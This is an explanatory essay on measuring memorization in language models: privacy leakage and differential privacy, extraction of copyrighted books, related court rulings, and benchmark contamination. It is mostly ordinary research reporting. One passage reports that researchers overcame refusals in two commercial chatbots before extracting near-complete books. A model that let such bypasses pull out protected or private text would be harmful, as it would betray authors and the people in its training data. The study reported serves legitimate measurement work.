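Kouam and colleagues recently adapted exposure to models that predict where people will go next from their past locations. These models learn from sequences of places much as language models learn from sequences of tokens. A model doesn't need to learn a random secret, such as an access code, to make these predictions, but it does need to learn people's daily routines, which are private. Random secrets are therefore a poor measure of the privacy risk in these models.

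Kouam and colleagues therefore compared each real journey in the training data with unseen journeys that followed a similar pattern of movement in other places. Each comparison set contained between 100 and 144,891 journeys, so the maximum possible exposure ranged from 6.6 bits for some people to 17.1 for others. To make the results comparable, they also reported each journey's rank as a share of its comparison set.

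If the model had memorized nothing and the comparison were fair, about 10% of training journeys would rank in the top 10%. With a simple neural network, the share was 21.8% for data from Shanghai, 67% for Shenzhen and 88.9% for a Japanese city. In the Shenzhen data, people with regular routines were memorized most, which is further evidence that repeated data also needs protection. An attacker also needed fewer attempts to reconstruct journeys with higher memorization scores.

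However, the comparison may exaggerate memorization. The researchers grouped similar journeys, trained the model on the most typical one in each group and used the others as controls. A typical journey may be easier to predict even for a model that has not trained on it. Choosing the training journey at random from each group would remove this bias.

Kouam and colleagues also planted one canary in each model, a made-up journey between random places. Its exposure was near the low end of the range for real journeys in one model and well above that of most real journeys in another. Some of this mismatch may be chance, since each model had only one canary, but it is still a good reason not to assume that real records are safe when a random canary has low exposure.

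### Differential privacy

The tests described so far can find leaks but cannot rule them out. Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one unit of data can affect the result of training. A training method has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if the following holds for every pair of training sets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and for every set of possible outcomes S:

P(outcome in S, training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S, training on D′) + δ

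The outcome is the trained model, so the limit also covers anything people later do with the model, including attacks not yet invented. Developers usually enforce the limit by capping how much each unit can change the weights in a training step and then adding random noise.

Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, is a recent example. Its developers report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, including a unit in the training set can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, apart from the tiny δ. Suppose someone making a million attempts would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting the home address from a model trained without the page that contains it. If the training set included the page, the chance would be at most about 7.4 in a million. By the same bound, a membership inference attack with a false-positive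 rate of 0.1% can detect at most about 0.74% of members.

This limit applies to every unit, however unusual, so it suits privacy much better than an average does. But VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person, so the guarantee is weakest for people whose details appear on many pages. If the address appears in five sequences, the limit on the multiplier rises from e² to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the chance in the example could be as high as 2%. With ten sequences, the guarantee no longer gives any useful limit, although the real leakage may be far smaller than it allows.

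A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own records can solve this by treating all of a patient's records as one unit, but a developer that trains on the web usually cannot, because it does not know which pages concern the same person.

Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences about a person from other people's data. Suppose thousands of records show that doctors prescribe a certain drug for only one disease. A model can learn this without any particular patient's record, and anyone who knows that the patient takes the drug can then infer the disease. The guarantee limits only how much the patient's own data affects the model.

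Chen and Shokri mention differential privacy as a defence against their attack but note that it often makes models noticeably less useful.

Canaries can help check that a developer has implemented differential privacy correctly. With an ε of 2, a canary that appears in only one unit has at most about a 0.7% chance of reaching 10 bits of exposure. If a developer plants 1,000 such canaries and 200 of them reach that level, the training software almost certainly has a fault.

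### What European authorities require of an "anonymous" model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explained how to assess such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case individually.

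According to the EDPB, the probability that someone could extract personal data directly from the model must be insignificant for any person whose data the developer used, and so must the probability of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB does not give a number for "insignificant".

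The standard applies to any person, so a low average rate of memorization is not enough. Authorities can ask for several other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence listed by the EDPB | Measure that could supply it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to extraction and to reproduction of training data | Extraction tests on personal details, with and without access to the weights | Covers only the prompts and details tested |
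| Resistance to membership inference | Strong attacks such as LiRA | Too expensive for the largest models |
| Ratio of training data to parameters | Storage capacity | Predicts average leakage, not leakage about one person |
| Privacy-preserving training | The ε, δ and unit of differential privacy | Weak for facts repeated across units |

The EDPB warns that when a model withstands known attacks, this is evidence only that it can resist those attacks. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. If an authority cannot confirm from the developer's documentation that the protections work, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

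Memorization tests do not cover everything in the EDPB's Opinion. Under the Opinion, authorities should check that no output relates to the people in the training data, and the EDPB notes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate. If a model gives the wrong address for one of these people, an extraction test records no leak, even though the answer is still about that person. A developer would need a separate test for false statements about real people.

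The EDPB has since published two relevant drafts, including *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), the same data may be anonymous for one organization under this draft and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If regulators apply this to language models, a model might be anonymous for a customer who sees only filtered answers but not for the developer who holds the weights. Auditors would then have to report results separately for each kind of access.

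The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) covers the data that developers collect before training. It suggests excluding websites that typically contain certain kinds of data, filtering text by its format, and replacing real data with synthetic data where feasible. A format filter can find most phone numbers, but it would probably miss a sentence that describes someone's house and street in ordinary words. Developers who filter their data therefore still need to test the model for leakage.

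### The four tests applied to privacy

The opening section proposed four tests for a measure. The table applies them to personal information.

| Measure | Rises with the harm? | Low when there is no harm? | Can anyone compute it on real models? | Keeps its meaning with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average discoverable rate | Barely, for a single record | No, harmless boilerplate raises it | Yes, with the training data | Poorly, because it depends on the mix of text and copies |
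| Extraction of personal details | Yes, for contents and links | Yes, with suitable controls | Yes, even outsiders can for details they know | Yes, if prompts and query budget stay fixed |
| Counterfactual memorization | Yes, if the researcher removes all of a person's data | Not always, since harmless but unusual text scores high | Only in small models or for planted text | Yes, but the cost becomes prohibitive |
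| Membership inference | Yes, where presence is sensitive | No, since presence is often harmless | Only weak attacks on large models | Average success can hide a few exposed people |
| Canary exposure | Yes, for planted secrets | Yes | Only the developer can | Yes, for the same kind of secret and number of copies |
| Unintended memorization, in bits | Yes, even for traces too weak to extract | Only with a suitable reference model | Yes, with token probabilities | For single records, but totals and averages hide them |

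Extraction of personal details tracks leakage best overall, but the result depends heavily on the prompts. Prompting with only a person's name tests what a stranger could learn. A low extraction rate on that test is little evidence of what a former employee could learn by prompting with the text before each phone number, if they have seen that text.

The table omits differential privacy because it is a guarantee rather than a measurement. Its ε means the same thing for models of any size, provided the unit of privacy stays the same. But ε gives only an upper limit on leakage, so a model with a weak guarantee, or none, may still leak very little.

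## Reproduction of protected works

A memorization measure can help answer three questions in copyright law: whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work, whether its outputs copy the work, and whether those outputs replace the work in the market. The answers can differ for the same work. For example, a model's weights may contain a copy of a novel that never appears in its outputs, or a chatbot may output a page of the novel without reducing the novel's sales.

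| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weights contain a copy? | Generation probabilities far above those of comparable unseen text, after any prompt | How rarely users receive the text |
| Do the outputs copy the work? | What the system produces with its safeguards on, after prompts that people might write | Traces in the weights too weak to extract |
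| Do the outputs replace the work? | How much continuous text a reader can get, at what cost, and whether sales suffer | Fragments that nobody could put in order without the book |

Whether a developer may copy books to train a model is a separate question, which a court can decide even if the model memorized nothing. American judges have still considered what models output when weighing it.

Whether a model's weights are legally a copy of a protected work matters most when a developer publishes them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out that if Llama 3.1 70B is legally a copy of a novel, every download could be an infringing distribution. The model had about 105,000 downloads from one site in May 2025. American courts can award up to $150,000 per infringed work and order infringing copies destroyed.

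### A map of one book

To find out how much of a particular book a model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues apply the probabilistic test along its whole length.

1. Take 100 tokens from the start of the book and split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
2. Compute the probability that the model generates the suffix after the prefix.
3. Move forward ten characters and repeat, until the end of the book.
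4. Give each character in the book the highest probability of any suffix that includes it.

*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters and therefore about 27,000 windows. Fifty tokens are roughly 200 characters, so about 20 suffixes include each character. The windows overlap this much because outsiders don't know where the developer cut the book into training sequences, and a cut in the wrong place might hide a memorized passage. The result is a map that shows where in the book memorization occurs. Cooper and colleagues summarize it as extraction coverage:

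coverage = characters inside at least one suffix with a probability of at least τ / characters in the book

The threshold τ was usually set at 0.1%, which is stricter than necessary for books, as a comparison with later books by the same authors showed.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half at random and chose the rest, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta. They found little or no memorization for most pairs of model and book. But with a threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

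The next table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the lawsuit against Meta. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | Coverage at τ = 1% | τ = 10% | τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
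| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size alone does not explain the difference between them. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions usually memorized more of a given book than older ones. The amount memorized also differed between companies' models. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, but about 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B.

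A model's weights can contain a book even when coverage with 50-token prefixes is low. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A defendant who reported only the lower figure would greatly understate how much of the book the model had stored.

### Why an average cannot settle a claim about one work

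Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. This average doesn't show how much of any one book the model memorized. If it had memorized 0.6% of every book, it would have memorized about 600 tokens of a 100,000-token novel, or a dozen scattered passages. If it had instead memorized some books completely and nothing from the others, the same 0.6% would amount to about 1,200 whole books of average length. The actual distribution is somewhere between these extremes, but the same average applies to Kadrey's books and J. K. Rowling's, which are at opposite ends of the range of memorization.

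Both sides in lawsuits have misused such evidence. AI companies cite low averages to argue that memorization is a rare bug, but a low average does not rebut a claim by the owner of a book that the model can reproduce. Authors cite striking extractions from famous books, which do not show that the model stored their own.

Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorization, because class members must share common issues of fact. A single lawsuit on behalf of all authors would have to treat *Sandman Slim* and *Harry Potter* alike. The objection is weaker for claims about how a developer acquired or copied its training books, since it may have handled them all the same way.

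### From stored passages to readable text

High coverage is good evidence about the weights, but it does not mean that a reader can get the book from the model. The prompts come from the book, so a reader would need at least half of it to try for the other half. Many passages would also take thousands of attempts, as with *The Da Vinci Code*, and the reader would not know which output was correct.

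For a few books, however, the distinction almost disappears. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter* and repeatedly fed its output back to it until it had generated the whole 304-page book. The text's similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, and most differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capitals. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most books they tested.

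The equivalent test for commercial chatbots has to work from outputs, because companies rarely reveal enough token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, use near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = length of the book reproduced in long, nearly exact runs / length of the book

A chatbot that outputs 8,000 words of an 80,000-word novel in a few long passages has a recall of 10%. If it scatters the same words across its outputs in six-word phrases, its recall is zero, because the measure excludes short matches.

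One study tested four systems in August and September 2025, using eleven books still in copyright and some in the public domain. It supplied a short opening from each book, after first overcoming refusals in two of the systems. Most experiments gave a recall of 10% or less. In the best run for *Harry Potter*, recall was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of two books in copyright and two in the public domain. Newer models have since replaced all four.

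Safeguards did not reliably prevent long reproduction in these tests, but the results don't give a rate for books in general. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had already memorized heavily, so a random selection would probably have given much lower figures. They also used different settings for each system and do not rank the systems by risk. A low score can have several causes. GPT-4.1 scored 4.0% because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score is weak evidence of how much of the book the weights hold.

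Near-verbatim recall also doesn't measure how much other text the system writes. If a chatbot mixes 8,000 words of the novel with 100,000 words of its own, its recall is still 10%, but few people would read the result instead of the book. For claims about market substitution, researchers should also report the share of the output that comes from the book, along with the cost and the number of attempts.

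### The dispute over book memorization coverage

The coverage of 85–90% mentioned in the opening section shows how far a measure's name can drift from what it counts. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported it for some copyrighted books after giving GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further training. Their measure, book memorization coverage, works as follows:

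1. Compare each output with the whole book and mark every run of at least five matching words.
2. Unmark words that belong to a five-word run in the prompt.
3. Discard any remaining run shorter than five words.
4. Combine the marks from all outputs, 100 for each excerpt of the book, and report the share of the book's words that carry a mark.

The prompts summarize the excerpt the model is supposed to write. Cooper objects to the length of the matches, the summaries, and the lack of a test on unseen books.

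A five-word match can be coincidental, and pooling outputs makes coincidental matches more likely. Cooper found 24 of 243 book-model pairs with coverage between 20% and 51%, even though no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its own excerpt.

The summaries create a different problem. Suppose the invented novel contains the sentence "That evening Marta and her brother rowed across to the island." The summary says that Marta, with her brother, rows over to the island in the evening. A capable model could easily turn this into "Marta and her brother rowed across to the island", which matches nine words of the novel. No five-word run in it appears in the summary, so step 2 removes nothing and all nine words count as memorized.

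A negative control would show how much these effects matter. This would mean running the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained, so that any coverage would be a false positive. The version of the paper that Cooper reviewed had no such test. It did include models further trained on synthetic stories and described their extraction as near zero, but Cooper noted that one of them still scored 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*.

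### What the revised paper adds

In a November 2026 version, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues added checks that answer part of this criticism. They break coverage down by match length and measure how much coverage arises between books and unrelated text.

| Comparison | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| One book with another, unrelated book | 0.9% |
| One book with outputs written for an unrelated book | 11.1% |
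| A book with outputs written for it, after training on the same author's other books | 35.2% |
| A book with outputs written for it, after training on a different author | 48.5% |

The first two rows show the effect of pooling. Both compare a book with unrelated text, but the pooled outputs are about 100 times as long as a book, and chance coverage is twelve times as high. The last two rows are well above 11.1%, so common phrases cannot explain most of the average result, though they can explain many of the lower individual scores.

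But the control doesn't test whether the model reassembled this book's names and events from the summaries, because the control outputs were written for an unrelated book and their prompts didn't mention them. Testing that would require an unseen book with its own summaries, which the revised paper still doesn't include.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether summaries closer to the excerpt led to longer matches. On average, the summaries contained 57% of the names in an excerpt and 20% of its other significant words. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model, none of four measures of overlap correlated above 0.09 with the longest run that the model reproduced. This is good evidence that the summaries do not produce the long runs, but weaker evidence about coverage, because the critics were concerned about the short runs.

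The long runs, which Cooper accepts as extraction, are the paper's strongest evidence. Some single outputs matched more than 460 consecutive words. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced runs of up to 2,680 words, and its coverage was 92%. Coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the version trained to follow instructions, then rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after further training on other text. Coverage of 10.5% is no higher than chance, so a test of the instruction-trained version alone could have missed the memorization. Together with the long runs, the later rise suggests that instruction training had hidden the text without removing it.

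The evidence for market substitution is much weaker. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues ask why anyone would comply with a paywall if an AI system delivers the content, but their paper is better evidence about the model's weights than about what readers can get. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or roughly $140 a book, and the outputs were fragments out of order. A reader could buy the book for far less.

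The long runs also raise the question of where a model got the text. The researchers searched for each book's 50 longest runs in two web collections of about four trillion tokens each. Even when they ignored case and punctuation, about 13% of the runs longer than 150 words appeared in neither collection. Since 80 of the 81 books were in known pirated libraries, they infer that some of the models were trained on complete pirated copies. That is plausible, but the two collections do not cover the whole web, and a developer may have bought and scanned books. The search is relevant to how the developer acquired the text, but whether the weights contain a copy does not depend on its source.

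### How courts have treated memorization

Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains the works it trained on. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled on a claim by GEMA, a German music collecting society, that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, reports that the court found that storing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in outputs were both unlawful. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) adds that the court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that wrongly attributing altered lyrics violated the authors' personality rights.

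The court inferred from the chatbot's outputs that the model's weights contained the lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München*, it compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. This is an informal version of the matched comparison. It works well for a whole verse, but a short refrain made of common phrases might need a test on songs the model had never seen.

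The effort needed to extract the lyrics also mattered. GEMA argued that simple queries were enough to obtain large parts of them, and Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports the court's view that such prompts do not make the user liable instead of the company. The argument for holding the developer responsible would be weaker if extraction had taken thousands of carefully designed attempts. Anyone who measures reproduction for a lawsuit should therefore report the prompts and the number of attempts along with the amount of text.

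An appeal against the ruling was pending in April 2026, according to lecture slides by the law professor Förster (2026). The court did not refer the case to the European Court of Justice. However, the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, notes that a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, could clarify the same questions of interpretation.

On 31 July 2026 the same Munich court ruled against Suno, an AI music company, over six well-known songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court again treated memorization in the model as reproduction. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording. These formats discard some of the original, but an MP3 of a song is still considered a copy. If other courts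 accept the comparison, measures that tolerate small differences will be closer to the legal test than exact matching is.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store its training data, so there was no infringement in the United Kingdom. The location of the copy matters because copyright is territorial. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that a British court cannot hear a claim based only on training that took place abroad, but could hear one about a model that is available in Britain and contains copies. They think proof of stored copies might have changed the result. It might have, but measurements on language models would not have supplied that proof, because the case concerned an image generator.

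In two American rulings from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges found that training on the authors' books was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The judge in *Bartz* did not extend this to Anthropic's pirated copies, and the parties later settled. The judge in *Kadrey* ruled for Meta.

Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of authors had brought compelling evidence that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Better measurements would probably not have helped most of the authors in *Kadrey*, since the sliding-window test found little memorization of most of their books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a substantial part of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, as the comparison with his later book showed. Even for Coates, a test of outputs would have been needed to show what users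 could get, because the map shows only what is in the weights.

Safeguards can also affect fair use. When authors sued Google for scanning their books, they warned that hackers might steal the scans, but the courts found Google's security impressive and the fear hypothetical. The US Copyright Office reasoned similarly about AI in May 2025, advising that the amount a developer copied should count less against it if the model has effective limits on reproducing protected text. Evidence that safeguards fail could therefore weaken a fair use defence, though how much depends on whether ordinary users could or would get past them. The chat-log counts from the *New York Times* lawsuit are more direct evidence of ordinary use, although they cover only particular works and companies.

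Authors can also argue that AI outputs harm their market without copying their words, by flooding it with competing books. The judge in *Kadrey* thought this could count against fair use, but found that the authors had not proved such harm. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) cites a separate article by two members of the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* team. According to the article's title, readers prefer the outputs of AI trained on copyrighted books to expert human writing. This kind of market harm could occur without any memorization, so even a perfect measure of memorization would not detect it.

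### Copying without the same words

Copyright protects more than exact wording. A close paraphrase can infringe, and so can a story that takes distinctive characters or a detailed sequence of events. Copyright does not protect general ideas, stock characters or bare facts. If a chatbot rewrote a chapter of the novel sentence by sentence, every measure in this section might give it a score near zero, as with an unauthorized translation, which shares almost no words with the original. A tolerance of five edits in 50 tokens catches changed spelling and punctuation, but it was not meant to catch paraphrases or translations.

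CopyBench, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built in 2024, tests for non-literal reproduction as well as literal copying. Non-literal tests need controls at least as much as verbatim ones do, because the prompt may supply the details that a model appears to have memorized. In one example from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, GPT-4o, before further training, was given a summary of the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and wrote a passage about a girl whose neighbours include two retired actresses and a man with a mouse circus. The passage follows Gaiman's plot closely in different words, but the prompt contained all of those details. To find out whether a model has memorized a plot, a researcher would have to give it much less, such as the title, and check which of the book's invented details it can supply. Even then, the model may have learned them from reviews or study guides. A court would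 still have to decide whether the details are protected and whether the output takes too many of them.

Verbatim measures also count text that the claimant does not own. To check their sliding-window method, Cooper and colleagues tested *We Were Eight Years in Power* on Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The model could reproduce text from only four small areas of the book, including passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama that it had probably learned elsewhere. Copyright notices and publishers' addresses cause similar matches. A researcher should remove such text before computing coverage, or run the test on a model like Phi 4 to find it.

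Famous lines from the book itself should count towards how much of the work a model contains, because they are the author's words, but they are weak evidence that the developer trained on the book. The seven largest models in the study all memorized the same two passages of Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote. A model may have learned those lines without training on the novel.

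The choice of edition can also distort the percentage of a book counted as memorized. The copy of *1984* in Books3 includes a foreword that Llama 3.1 70B had not memorized, and the copy of *Harry Potter* ends with the first chapter of the sequel. The percentage should cover only the work in dispute. Copyright also expires at different times in different countries, so the same high score may matter in one country but not in another.

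### The four tests applied to copyright

| Measure | Rises with the harm? | Low when there is no harm? | Can anyone compute it on real models? | Keeps its meaning with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average discoverable rate | Barely, for a single work | No, licences and public-domain text raise it | Yes, with the training data | Poorly, because it depends on the mix of text and copies |
| Sliding-window coverage | Yes, for copies in the weights | Yes, after removing text the claimant does not own | Yes, with the book and token probabilities | Yes, if unseen books are used to check the threshold |
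| Near-verbatim recall | Yes, for copying in outputs | Yes, for works still in copyright | Yes, even on commercial chatbots | Only with the same prompts, safeguards and budget |
| Pooled five-word coverage | Loosely | No, unrelated outputs reach about 11% | Yes, but at high cost | Doubtful, since better models can follow a summary more closely |
| Counterfactual memorization | Yes, if the researcher removes every copy and extract | No, freely licensed text can score high | Only in small models or for planted text | Yes, but the cost becomes prohibitive |
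| Membership inference | No, a model can train on a book and store almost none of it | No | Sometimes, by combining many passages | Poorly, since larger training sets make it harder |

Sliding-window coverage is the best available measure of whether a model's weights contain a particular book, and near-verbatim recall is the best measure of whether a system's outputs copy it. High recall is also strong evidence that the weights contain the book, because a system can hardly produce a whole novel from its opening line without having stored it, unless it can look the text up. High coverage is not strong evidence that outputs will copy the book, because a system may refuse to reproduce the text, as GPT-4.1 did, and some passages appear only after thousands of attempts.

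No measure in the table covers market substitution. An economist could compare sales of heavily memorized books with those of similar books before and after a model's release, or show readers the model's outputs and ask whether they would still buy the original. Memorization scores would help choose the books for such a study, but evidence of harm would have to come from readers' behavior.

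## Contamination of evaluations

Checking a benchmark for contamination involves finding out whether the test was in the training data, whether the model can recite it, and whether the exposure changed the score. A test can be in the training data without the model being able to recite it, and the model can be able to recite it without any effect on the score.

Benchmark questions in a model's training data may have no lasting effect on its accuracy. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) put 12 copies of each benchmark question they were testing into a small model's training data. After enough training on other text, they could not detect a difference between the model's accuracy on those questions and on questions they had left out.

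A model may also recite an answer it would have got right anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a bug fix from a coding benchmark when given only the task's ID. The fix changes the end of one text pattern. A capable model could probably work that out from the bug report, in which case reciting the fix does not raise its score.

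Finally, contamination can raise a model's score even if the model cannot recite the test. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, training a 350-million-parameter model on four copies of each question raised its accuracy by 11 points, although models rarely reproduce a passage word for word after so few copies.

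### Looking for the test

Researchers usually check whether test questions appear in the training data with an overlap count. They search the data for strings of consecutive tokens from each question and flag the question if enough of it matches. Developers have disagreed about how much is enough. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* that GPT-3's developers flagged a question if one string of 8 to 13 tokens matched. PaLM's developers required more than 70% of a question's strings to match, and GPT-4's checked three random strings of 50 characters.

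Overlap counts miss paraphrases and translations. Liu and colleagues showed in deletion experiments that a model can still learn a text from the near-copies left after deleting exact matches.

Outsiders cannot search the training data, so some search the web for benchmark questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, the search results contained much of the question along with the correct answer. This shows that those questions are easy to find online, but it does not show that any developer trained on them.

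Recitation probes test the model itself. Reddy M and Karmakar hid a word of the question or one of the wrong options and asked six models to fill it in. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions. They compared the result with random guessing, but a missing word is often easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, and so is a wrong option when the others follow a pattern. Without a matched comparison on new questions, the figure could mostly reflect good guessing. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, recovered no missing word exactly and answered only 29% of a set of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, which is close to chance. A fault in how the researchers read its answers seems a more likely explanation for these results than the unusual form of memorization they propose.

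One likelihood test compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. A model that was not trained on the benchmark file would not be expected to favour the published order, so a clear preference for that order is strong evidence that the file was in the training data. The test misses questions that appeared in the training data one at a time in forum posts, and it does not measure how much the exposure raised the model's score.

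### ConTAM

Singh and colleagues' method, ConTAM, judges an overlap measure by whether models do better on the questions it flags.

1. Give each question an overlap score from 0 to 1, such as the share of its tokens in the longest string that also occurs in the training data.
2. Choose a threshold, and call the questions above it contaminated and the rest clean.
3. Subtract the model's accuracy on the clean questions from its accuracy on the whole benchmark. The result is the estimated performance gain.
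4. Repeat with other thresholds, and keep the one with the largest gain relative to the sampling error.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. A model answers 85% of the 400 flagged questions correctly and 70% of the 600 clean ones, so its overall score is 76% and the estimated gain is 6 points. For step 4, Singh and colleagues calculate

z = gain / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean questions. Here σ is about 0.43, so z is about 3.4, far more than chance would usually produce at a single threshold.

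One study applied four overlap measures to 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models. The best measure was the share of a question covered by its longest match. It detected a significant gain in 54 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 33 to 37 for the other measures, which add up all the matches in a question. Adding up matches can flag a question whose stock phrases come from many unrelated pages. Measures that required matches longer than eight tokens, or more than one occurrence in the training data, missed questions on which the models did better.

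For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain from contamination was 18 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Up to about half the questions in two other benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, matched the training data, but there was no significant gain in score.

The estimated gain is only a correlation. Questions made of common phrases are more likely to match the training data and may also be easier. Choosing the measure and threshold that give the strongest result also tends to exaggerate the gain. A useful check is to test a model trained on different data. If it also does better on the flagged questions, they are probably easier.

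ConTAM is also a poor way to show that contamination is harmless, because it counts flagged questions as false alarms when they bring no gain. For the Pythia models, up to about 90% of some benchmarks matched under the loosest settings without any gain. The matches may have been meaningless, or the models may have been too weak to benefit from real ones, and ConTAM cannot distinguish these cases.

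### Copies, model size and forgetting

Bordt and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by deciding at random which questions the models would see. They mixed seven multiple-choice benchmarks, removed near-duplicate questions, and inserted different subsets into the training data up to 144 times. They held out another 10,000 questions. The next table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

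| Parameters | Never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

At 20 training tokens per parameter, the smallest model trained on 12 copies of the test data outscores the uncontaminated model 13 times its size. But current models train on far more tokens per parameter, and additional text weakens the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies raised its score by 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter and had no detectable effect at 300.

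Bordt and colleagues tested how quickly models forget by inserting all the copies during one early part of training. After a further 100 tokens per parameter of new text, even questions with 144 copies no longer had an advantage. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, some of the advantage remained. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through OLMo-7B's training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared during the next 13% of the remaining training.

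Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The share of an update made at step s that is left at the final step T is

(1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the decay. If γλ is 0.00003 throughout, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In a small model, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This is a rough argument, because early data also affects what a model learns later. They also warn against applying their results to privacy, since models may forget unique strings differently.

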